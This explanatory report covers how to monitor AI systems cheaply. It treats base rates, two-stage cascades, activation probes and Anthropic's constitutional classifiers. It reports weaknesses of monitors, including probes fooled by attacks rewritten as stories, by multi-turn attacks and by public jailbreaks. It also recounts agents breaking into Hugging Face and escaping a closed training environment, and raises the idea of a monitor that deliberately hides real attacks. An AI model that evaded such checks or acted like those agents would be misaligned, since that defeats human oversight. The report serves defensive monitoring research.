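# Monitoring AI systems well and cheaply, including when their activity is spread over many accounts, agents and machines

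## Why rare harm makes monitoring expensive

AI monitoring means checking an AI system's activity for signs of harm, during use or soon afterwards. Companies that build AI models do it, and so do businesses that put those models into their products. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, places monitoring between two other forms of oversight, which are audits before a model's release and investigations after an incident. The monitor can be a short program, a second AI model or a person.

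Some of the harm comes from misuse, as when a user asks a chatbot for help with fraud, malicious software or a weapon. Other harm comes from the systems themselves, especially agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, running commands and editing files as they go. An agent may do something that nobody asked for or allowed, such as getting out of the closed environment its developer meant to keep it in. Researchers call it misalignment when a model's behavior departs from what its developer intends. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names both misuse and misalignment as the dangers to guard against once a model is in public use.

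A monitor's findings depend on what it can read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists an agent's actions, its outputs, its neural activations (the internal numbers a model computes while it works) and its chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer or act. Actions and outputs show what happened, and the chain of thought may also show what the model was trying to do. For that reason, Saxe, Shlegeris and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers invest in monitoring it alongside their existing safety methods. They added that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, and that developers' later design choices could make the chain of thought less readable. People can't interpret raw activations by reading them, but small classifiers called activation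 probes can score them cheaply. A transcript is the record of one conversation or agent run, including messages, tool calls and, where the company keeps it, the chain of thought.

Monitors also differ in when they run. A blocking monitor must finish before the answer reaches the user or the command executes, so it can prevent the harm. An after-the-fact monitor reviews the record once the action has been taken. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how AI companies use after-the-fact monitoring on their internal agents. Separate models review the transcripts and flag suspicious ones, then human reviewers judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. This kind of monitoring adds no delay and can limit damage, but it cannot prevent the action under review.

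### The measures and the costs

Recall is the share of examined harmful cases that a monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful before any monitoring, and coverage is the share of relevant activity that a monitor examines.

Most monitors give each case a score and flag the cases that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUROC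 of 0.5, while a monitor that scores every harmful case above every harmless one has an AUROC of 1.

The AUROC can be a poor guide when harm is rare. A monitor that scores every harmful case above 99% of the harmless ones and below the remaining 1% has an AUROC of 0.99, which looks excellent. Yet in 10 million conversations, about 100,000 harmless ones would score above every harmful one, so a team that could read only the top 1,000 would find no harmful ones.

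Running a monitor takes computing and human review, causes delay, and loses the goodwill of harmless users whose requests it refuses. Better monitoring takes more computing. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that a weak monitor watching a strong agent detects more when it uses more computing per judgement, and that extra computing helps more when the monitor can read the agent's chain of thought. The paper also found that a developer could make an agent easier to monitor by replacing a model that runs at low reasoning effort with a smaller, equally capable one that runs at higher effort, though this uses more computing overall.

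Delay matters mostly for blocking monitors, because a user or an agent has to wait for each verdict. Blocking also leads to refusals, which probably most affect people whose honest work looks like misuse, such as security researchers who study malicious software. Monitoring after the fact always requires human review, and the cost of that review depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms.

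### The base rate

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 90 of the harmful conversations but also flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. Lowering the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, would still leave about 1,000 false flags a day, and only about 8% of flags would be correct.

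With $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}.$$

Here $b$ is one in 100,000. In the table, recall is fixed at 90% and a person takes five minutes to judge a flag, a figure assumed for illustration.

| False positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision | Hours of review a day |
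|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% | about 8,300 |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | about 840 |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | about 90 |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | about 16 |

The workload in the top row requires more than a thousand people working eight-hour days, compared with two for the bottom row. Improving recall does very little here. At the 0.01% rate, catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise precision from 8% to about 9%.

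*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines this problem in computer security, applying Bayes' theorem to systems that search computer logs for break-ins. It starts with a medical example. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people so greatly outnumber sick ones. The fallacy gets its name because people tend to ignore the base rate, meaning how common the disease is, when they estimate that chance.

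Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each touching about ten records. That makes about 20 intrusive records in a million. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, a more realistic detection rate of 70% lowers the share of real alarms only to 58%. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detectors.

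Axelsson also worried about the person who answers the alarms. He assumed a single security officer with other duties, who would tolerate at most one false alarm for every real one. He had no experiments from computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would already have lost faith in the device at that rate. He also recalled old advice to burglars to go in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. On his argument, low precision wastes reviewers' time and also teaches them to dismiss real cases. Axelsson published no measurement of how far this lowers recall, and the effect on people reviewing AI transcripts may differ.

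When the monitor in the example doesn't flag a conversation, the probability that the conversation is harmless is above 99.999%. That figure means very little, because a monitor that never flagged anything would also be right 99.999% of the time.

The table also overstates the monitor's performance, because it holds recall at 90% in every row. In practice, getting fewer false alarms from the same monitor means raising the threshold, which lowers recall. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of the same width, and the AUROC is 0.99. The monitor's recall is then about 83% at a false positive rate of 1%, but about 33% at 0.01%. Reaching the lower false positive rates in the table while keeping recall at 90% takes a better monitor, which usually costs more.

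### Two monitors in a row

A costly monitor need not read everything. In a cascade, a cheap monitor sees all the traffic and passes only the suspicious cases to an expensive one. Let the first stage cost $c_1$ per case and the second $c_2$, and let $p$ be the share of cases that the first stage passes on. Every case incurs the first cost and a share $p$ incurs the second as well, so the average cost per case is

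$$C = c_1 + p\,c_2.$$

A harmful case produces a flag at the end only if both stages catch it. The recall of the whole is therefore

$$R = r_1 \times r_2,$$

where $r_2$ is the recall of the second stage on the harmful cases that actually reach it.

Suppose the expensive monitor costs 1 unit per item and the cheap one costs 0.001. If the cheap monitor passes on 5% of traffic, the average cost per item is $0.001 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.051$. If each monitor catches 95% of the harmful items it sees, the overall recall is $0.95 \times 0.95$, or about 90%. If the expensive monitor would also catch 95% when run on all the traffic, the developer gives up about five percentage points of recall to save about 95% of the computing.

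Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the second term. Making the first stage free would cut the total cost by only 2%, whereas halving the share of cases it passes on would nearly halve the total. Because harmful cases are so rare, that share is almost equal to the first stage's false positive rate. A first stage can therefore wrongly flag one harmless case in twenty and still be useful, though that error rate would be unworkable if its flags went straight to people. It must miss few harmful cases, however, because the second stage checks only what the first passes on. OpenAI has built its internal monitoring on this principle. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), the company tunes its first layer to catch as many possible risks as it can, accepting some false alarms, and reserves heavier computing for cases that need a closer look.

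The false positive rates of the two stages multiply, just as their recalls do. In the service with 10 million conversations, the first stage sends on about 500,000. To keep false flags to 1,000 a day, the second stage can flag only one in 500 of the harmless conversations it receives. These are harder to clear than ordinary conversations because the first stage has already picked them out as suspicious. A false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic will therefore be too low for the second stage.

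The second monitor's recall on the cases that reach it can be higher or lower than its recall on harmful cases in general. It is higher if the same disguises fool both monitors, because most of the cases the second would miss never get past the first. If each monitor has 95% recall when tested alone, the cascade's recall can be anywhere from 90% to 95%, depending on how much the cases they miss overlap. A developer can measure it only by sending known harmful cases through the whole pipeline.

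### Spending a fixed budget

Whatever the design, someone eventually has to choose which cases to review, because the number of reviews is fixed at, say, 1,000 a day. One way to choose is to flag every case whose likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the case is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the case is harmless. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no rule with the same false positive rate has higher recall, a result now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

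Suppose a rule flags a batch of cases with a ratio of 50 but not another batch with a ratio of 200, and both batches contain the same number of harmless cases. The second batch then contains four times as many harmful cases, so flagging it instead of the first catches more harmful cases with the same number of false alarms. A rule that no such swap can improve is the threshold rule.

For a monitoring team, this means ranking all cases by likelihood ratio and reviewing them from the top until the budget runs out. When harm is rare, almost every flag is false, so limiting reviews is nearly the same as limiting false positives. Ranking by the probability of harm gives the same order, because the base rate multiplies every case's odds by the same factor. A badly calibrated score can therefore still rank cases well.

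At a base rate of one in 100,000, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 to make a case as likely to be harmful as not. A flag from the monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a ratio of 90. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% with the same recall raises the ratio to 9,000, which gives the 8% precision.

If two monitors read different evidence, such as a model's activations and its written answer, then by the lemma, merging their evidence into a single ratio is preferable to flagging whenever either one fires. If the two kinds of evidence are independent both among harmful cases and among harmless ones, the merged ratio is the product of the two monitors' ratios.

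In practice, nobody knows the true ratio, and a monitor's score only estimates it. The lemma also assumes one fixed pattern of harmful behaviour and one of harmless behaviour, but misuse takes many forms and the people behind it change their methods. The best ranking for finding fraud may be poor for finding weapons work. Some harms are also worse than others, and some reviews take longer, so it makes sense to rank cases by expected harm prevented per hour of review. This can put an unlikely catastrophe above a minor harm that is much more likely.

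### From a flag to a harm stopped

A flag by itself stops nothing. An after-the-fact monitor prevents harm only if it examined the activity, flagged it, and somebody acted while action could still help. The chance that all three happen is

$$\text{coverage} \times \text{recall} \times \text{timely response},$$

where each factor is conditional on the one before: recall among the harmful cases that the monitor examined, and timely response among those that it flagged. With 90% coverage, 90% recall and a timely response to 80% of flags, the system stops about 65% of harmful cases. Raising recall to 99% lifts that to about 71%. Halving coverage cuts it to about 32%.

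Coverage of harmful activity matters most here, and it may be lower than coverage of traffic as a whole. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), from a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that OpenAI admitted the incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where it was not running its misalignment monitors. The quality of those monitors made no difference at that point because they covered none of the relevant activity. In September, by contrast, a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case three minutes later.

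Companies seldom publish figures for every stage of their monitoring. GovAI knew of only two, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about after-the-fact monitoring of their internal agents, and judged that outsiders could not tell from it how well the monitoring works. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain harmful actions a misaligned model might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how many pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees had flagged independently, which proves little if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies report the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers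 escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. These figures would let an outsider estimate the chance that monitoring catches a real attack, provided that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

The chain assumes that the monitor is honest. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) treats honesty as a claim for independent evaluators to test separately, alongside coverage and the ability to detect. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so an agent and its monitor may share the same faults. A monitor that did well on synthetic attacks but deliberately didn't report a real one would have high measured recall despite being useless in practice.

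For a blocking monitor the last factor is close to 1, because each flag automatically triggers a block. The drawbacks for the developer are delay and refusals. After-the-fact monitoring has to be fast to keep that factor high, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the purpose of its own system as letting responders intervene before an incident escalates.

### What counts as one case

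All these rates depend on what the monitor judges as a single case, which can be one message, one transcript, one account, or a group of accounts or agents. Two monitors with the same false positive rate can produce very different amounts of work if they use different units. At a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, a monitor that judges each of the million daily log records in Axelsson's example separately would raise 1,000 false alarms a day, while one that groups every ten records into one event would raise 100.

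Reviewing narrow units, such as single messages, is cheap but leaves out context. A message can look innocent until it is read with the rest of its conversation. Activity can also be distributed, meaning that its purpose shows only when someone reads records from several conversations, accounts, agents or machines together. For example, one account asks for a list of a company's staff, another for a copy of its login page, and a third for a program that sends email in bulk. Each request has plenty of honest uses, so a monitor that reads one transcript at a time may classify all three correctly on the evidence it has and still miss the fraud they serve together.

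Monitoring a wider unit takes more compute, even within one transcript. A monitor that rereads the whole record after every step of an agent's 100-step run reads 5,050 steps in total instead of 100, unless it can store and reuse its earlier work.

To monitor an account, the developer has to keep evidence over time so that a stateful monitor can use it to judge later activity. If a monitor's errors were independent, requiring flags on two conversations would cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01%, while recall would fall from 90% to 81%. But errors are not independent, because a security researcher who sets off the monitor on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday. Waiting for a second flag also gives a real offender more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies this choice for computer networks, where acting on every signal is costly because so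 few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. The paper proposes policies for how long to wait before responding to signals about a user.

Groups are the most expensive unit to monitor because the monitor has no list of which accounts or agents belong together. A million accounts form about 500 billion possible pairs, and even more possible groups of three or more. No monitor can read them all, so the developer needs a cheap way to guess which records to compare before the monitor reads them closely.

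## Activation probes as a cheap first filter

The first stage of a cascade has to use little compute and miss few harmful cases. Activation probes easily meet the first requirement. The second is harder, and several recent studies measure how close probes come to meeting it.

### Building a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations carry information about what the text means, which the model needs to continue the text. A probe turns these activations into a single score.

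To train a probe, the developer starts with examples labelled harmful or harmless. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used about 3,200 such examples to train probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer runs each example through the model that the probe will monitor and saves the activations from one layer, often near the middle. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared layers of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and chose layer 31 of 80.

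In the simplest design, the probe has one weight for each number in a token's activations. Write $x_j$ for the activations at token $j$ of a text with $n$ tokens, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant. The score is

$$s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j.$$

Each $w^\top x_j$ is a weighted sum that scores one token. The probe combines the tokens into one result, a step called pooling, by averaging their scores over the text. A standard function then converts $s$ to a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until harmful examples come out near 1 and harmless ones near 0.

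A plain average treats every token alike. An attention probe also learns which tokens should count, using a second set of weights $q$:

$$s = b + \frac{\sum_j e^{q^\top x_j}\; v^\top x_j}{\sum_j e^{q^\top x_j}}.$$

Here $v$ scores each token as $w$ did, and $q$ sets how much that token contributes. McKenzie and colleagues show a prompt in which the word "jammer" scores high but most of the attention falls on "research" and "purposes", so the probe rates the whole prompt as low-stakes. That rating may be right, but it also suggests an obvious way to fool the probe. Other designs take the highest single-token score, or the highest average over a short run of tokens. The choice of pooling matters a great deal for long inputs.

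Finally, the developer uses examples kept out of training to pick a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

Probes add almost no computation, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token it reads. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, performs about 16,000, or a millionth as many. An attention probe needs nearly as little computation. It can keep running totals of the numerator and denominator of its fraction and update both with each new token, which avoids the rereading that makes a language-model monitor use so much computation on long agent runs.

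Only whoever runs the model can use probes to make monitoring cheaper. A business that uses a model through someone else's service usually gets text but no activations. Each probe also works on only one model, so the developer has to train a new probe for each new model.

### A probe for high stakes

McKenzie and colleagues target high-stakes interactions, a broader category than misuse. They call an interaction high-stakes when the model's output or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. This includes requests for medical or investment advice as well as requests for help with a crime, so most of what such a probe flags will be innocent but deserve a closer look.

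They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the training data. When they asked for examples directly, certain words revealed how high the stakes were, and a probe could have learned to detect those words instead of the stakes. So they had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write requests for each one in varying tones, lengths and languages. They dropped examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or that a simple word-counting classifier could sort.

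They tested the probes on six existing datasets, five of natural text and one synthetic, including medical notes, conversations with chatbots and prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too, and human annotators who checked the labels mostly agreed with them. The best probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, about the same as monitors built from models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using about a millionth of the compute. Prompted models of 27 and 70 billion parameters did better.

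The results look weaker at the low false positive rates that matter when harm is rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither was good enough to use alone where a false alarm affects a user. They suggest using the probe as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches far more high-stakes cases. But if the probe sends 30% of traffic to a second monitor, filtering can save at most 70% of the computing that monitor would need to check everything, however little computing the probe uses. Real traffic would probably be harder to classify, because the researchers had removed ambiguous cases from the test sets.

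Adding just 32 real labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it, and with larger samples it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The synthetic data remained useful even alongside 256 real examples. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the researchers didn't give the language-model monitors the same extra training. Half of the added examples were high-stakes, and such examples are hard to find when misuse is rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, finding the 16 needed for a set of 32 means searching about 1.6 million conversations, unless testers write them.

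The researchers then paired the probe with a language model. They ranked all cases by probe score, sent those nearest the median to the language model, and averaged the two scores. The other cases kept their probe scores. This combination beat either method alone for every language model except the strongest, Llama 3.3 70B. With that model, the combination came close to the language model's accuracy while using much less computation. One 8-billion-parameter monitor did as well reading only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain as it did reading all of them. Adding a 1-billion-parameter monitor improved on the probe's results even though that monitor alone was worse than the probe, which suggests the two make different mistakes.

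A developer couldn't copy this routing rule directly. The researchers had built test sets that were half high-stakes and half low-stakes cases, so the median score fell between the two groups. When one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the median conversation is an ordinary harmless one, and the cases that need a second check are near the top of the ranking.

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about a hundred awkward prompts by hand. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". It wrongly rated prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering" as low-stakes, and its score for a request for instructions on harassing people could fall when that request came after one for a holiday itinerary in Barcelona.

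### Probes against separate classifiers

Using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate classifier to filter requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how much of this added cost Anthropic could avoid by reusing the main model's computation (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

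The researchers trained every classifier on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included disguises that were not in the training data and about 2,500 attacks by human testers on earlier classifiers. They compared the classifiers using a version of the AUROC restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and weighted towards the lower rates.

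The researchers tried probes, separate models of several sizes, and a classifier made by retraining only the final layer of the main model. Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential, so the figures below are the researchers' illustrative ones for how much computing each method uses, as a share of the main model's.

| Classifier | Added computing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 0.1% | worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
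| Probe, moving average | 0.1% | between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on an added question about harm | 3% | about the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained final layer | 4.25% | about the same as a separate model costing 25% |

The moving-average probe scores each token and keeps a running average, made up of half the new score and half the previous average. It outputs the highest value this average reaches. A short harmful passage can therefore raise the output even when harmless text surrounds it, whereas a plain average dilutes the passage's effect. Retraining more than one layer brought no clear improvement.

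Putting either the moving-average probe or the single retrained layer in front of the full-size classifier cut computing more than tenfold without much loss in detection. The probe was the better choice when the budget was below 5% of the computing the full classifier needs. Some two-stage systems did slightly better than the full classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this was because the two stages made different errors, so the first stage removed more false alarms than real attacks.

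However, nobody in this experiment was attacking the probes. The human testers had written their prompts to get past other classifiers, so the results don't show how well a probe works against someone who keeps trying until they get past it. If an attacker finds a way to disguise prompts that reliably gets them past the first stage, those prompts never reach the second.

### Spending more on hard cases

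The cascades above jump from a nearly free probe straight to a language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, put intermediate steps inside the probe itself. Their truncated polynomial classifier begins as a linear probe and adds terms of higher and higher order:

$$s = b + w^\top z + \sum_{k=2}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r^{[k]}\left(z^\top u_r^{[k]}\right)^k,$$

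where $z$ is the average of the activations over the text, and training sets $w$, $u$ and $\lambda$. A linear probe adds up the evidence from each activation separately. The squared terms also contain products of pairs, so the classifier can treat a combination as suspicious when neither part is suspicious alone.

The researchers train the linear part first, freeze it, and then train one order at a time, so the classifier still works if it stops early. In use, it estimates the probability of harm after each order and stops once the estimate is clearly high or clearly low.

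The comparison of five orders with a plain linear probe used four models and WildGuardMix, a public dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to deceive. The gain in F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, ranged from almost nothing to 1.35 points on a scale of 100, although accuracy rose by up to 10% for particular categories of harm. Stopping early on easy prompts often matched the performance of the full classifier while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

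This design saves very little for a developer who already has a language model as the second stage, because the probe accounted for a negligible part of the cost. The extra accuracy is worth having, because the language model doesn't have to read the cases that the probe settles correctly. The design may better suit someone with no second stage.

### Long inputs

Prompts to Gemini, Google's family of language models, can run to about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes mainly on short prompts, then tested them on cyberattack requests placed at the start, near the end or at the very end of very long blocks of code. The plain-average probe missed 99% of the requests because it averaged over so much harmless code that the request barely affected the result. The attention probe, which should in principle have picked out the important tokens, still missed 88%.

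Scoring each prompt by its highest-scoring token fixed the misses but caused false alarms, because in a prompt of 900,000 tokens some harmless token is likely to score high by chance. One probe that used this method caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work slides a ten-token window along the text, computes an attention-weighted average within each window, and takes the highest average. A harmful request therefore stands out anywhere in the text, and a single odd token has less influence. A second successful design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs.

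| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Attention | 88% | 0% | 43% |
| Moving average | 1.7% | 14% | 14% |
| Highest single tokens | 0% | 44% | 4% |
| Best ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 28% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 36% |
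| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 21% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations for so much text don't fit in the chips' memory. Changing the pooling gave most of the benefit without that expense.

Better pooling did not fix the weakness shown in the last column. The ten-token-window probe missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story. It also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job. The designs that caught the most disguised attacks raised too many false alarms to be usable.

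In the combined system, the probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. Together they had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Flash read fewer than one prompt in ten (the paper gives 8% in one place and about 3% in another). Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide and overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the pair did about as well as Flash alone.

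Google has since put probes informed by this work into the public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic has also built probes into the classifiers it deploys. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did little to reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Every classifier they tested, including language models, missed some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) made with publicly known techniques.

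### Whether the original computation matters

Reusing activations saves computing. It might also improve accuracy, if the activations contain information about what the model was doing that doesn't show in the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested this with four open models of 12 to 32 billion parameters in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (October 2026).

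In the main task, the model was given a hint about which answer the user preferred, then read an online anecdote and judged whether its writer was in the wrong. The monitor had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer. In the other task, an agent reviewed a proposed code change, and the material it retrieved contained a planted instruction to accept the change. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so there was no chain of thought for a monitor to read.

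Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on after the conversation to answer a yes-or-no question about it. It could draw on every layer of the model, which made it more powerful than an ordinary probe. The researchers trained some monitors on the activations behind the original answer and others on activations the same model produced when it processed an altered version of the exchange. To alter the exchange, they paraphrased the text, packed the same words into a single message, or added an instruction at the start identifying it as a replay.

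On the hint task, the monitors reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 with the original activations, 0.95 to 0.97 with the same words in a different format or with the added instruction, and 0.87 to 0.91 with the paraphrase. The original activations gave a consistent but small advantage of at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The advantage was often larger when rewording the question changed whether the hint had made a difference.

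All of these activations came from the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different model's activations would work as well. The earlier research that Oldfield and colleagues review is mixed. One study found that some models explain their own activations better than other models can, while more recent studies found no consistent benefit from activations over text alone.

Anthropic's comparison offers indirect evidence on this, because a separate classifier is also a model that reads the same text and computes its own activations. A separate model costing 25% as much as the main one did about as well as the retrained final layer. Another model's activations can evidently work too, but computing them costs extra. For a misuse filter, where the answer depends mostly on what the user wrote, lower cost is probably a better argument for probes than the small gain in accuracy. That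 gain could matter more for an agent whose transcript looks innocent.

### Harms outside the training data

The main experiments in these studies mostly test new forms of the same kind of harm. Cunningham and colleagues tested new disguises for questions about biological weapons, and Kramár and colleagues tested longer or better-hidden cyberattack requests. Even then, the ten-token-window probe missed from about 2% of known jailbreaks to 42% of the stories. There is no evident reason to expect a probe trained only on cyberattacks to detect fraud.

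McKenzie and colleagues come closest to testing a probe on unfamiliar harm. They trained their probe entirely on synthetic text and took no development examples from two of their six test sets. The probe did well on those two sets, so it could apply a concept learned from synthetic text to natural writing. But the concept was broad and the synthetic examples covered many subjects, so the test sets may not have contained any new kind of danger. The researchers warn that developers must choose in advance which concepts to monitor, and may miss harms involving any concept they overlook.

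Running many probes is a partial solution, since each takes little compute, but their false alarms add up. Twenty probes that each flag a different 1% of harmless traffic would together send 20% of it to the second stage. A single probe for a broad category such as high-stakes activity covers more cases, but it also passes on a lot of harmless traffic.

A developer can also send a random sample of conversations to the more expensive second monitor, whatever the probe's score. Suppose that 100 of the service's 10 million daily conversations involve a new kind of harm that the probe never flags. A 1% sample would contain one of these on an average day. If the second monitor has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%, the sample would produce about one true flag and ten false ones a day. One true flag a day is far too few to stop the harm, but reviewers would probably notice the new kind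 of harm within a few days and could start collecting examples for another probe.

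## How Anthropic cut the cost of its input and output classifiers

Anthropic runs classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are blocking monitors, so every false alarm blocks an answer to an honest user. The version Anthropic described in early 2025 added almost a quarter to the cost of running a model. A year later, it had a version that starts with an activation probe and adds about 1%.

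### Training from a written list

The first generation of classifiers began with a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content to block or allow. In the chemical weapons version from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the blocked list covers topics such as obtaining restricted chemicals, and the allowed list covers school chemistry and common medicines. The allowed list also includes fraud, computer viruses and other crimes, because this classifier had to recognise only chemical weapons.

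A version of Claude without safety training wrote requests and answers for each item on the lists. To add variety, the researchers had models translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. Leaving out the examples from the allowed list made the classifiers much worse at stopping attacks, probably because the researchers then had to raise the threshold to avoid blocking harmless requests.

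One classifier read the user's input before the model answered, and a second read the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could start reading before the answer was finished, but they might see something harmful before the cut. In a test with 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks, the cut came too late about 1.2% of the time.

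### What the first generation cost and stopped

Both classifiers were retrained copies of the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they monitored the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues estimated the added cost at 23.7%, using Anthropic's prices and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges. Inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so input made up roughly 97% of the text the classifiers processed.

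On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this rise was not statistically significant. The effect was larger for chemistry, where the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of ordinary users' questions and 26% of a set of very difficult problems. But they cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

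Sharma and colleagues also offered money for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, 183 active participants found none that got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model gives. But they were attacking an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so their failure is weak evidence that the practical version resists universal jailbreaks.

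For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get past a system that guarded against chemical weapons questions. Of the 339 people who passed at least one of the eight questions, four passed all eight, none of them in the first five days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal. The test conditions helped attackers, because an automatic grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the system's classifiers unchanged all week.

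### Judging the answer with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers later found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on a system with separate input and output classifiers. An attack counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Such attacks can make the model's answers worse. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74%, one to 32% and the other to 49%.

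The output classifier checked answers without the request, and some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside it. The researchers replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which processes the request first and then checks the answer in batches of tokens, with the request still in context. It could work alongside an output classifier, but they tested it alone. They didn't need a new training method because the existing input classifier already worked well for checking requests and answers together.

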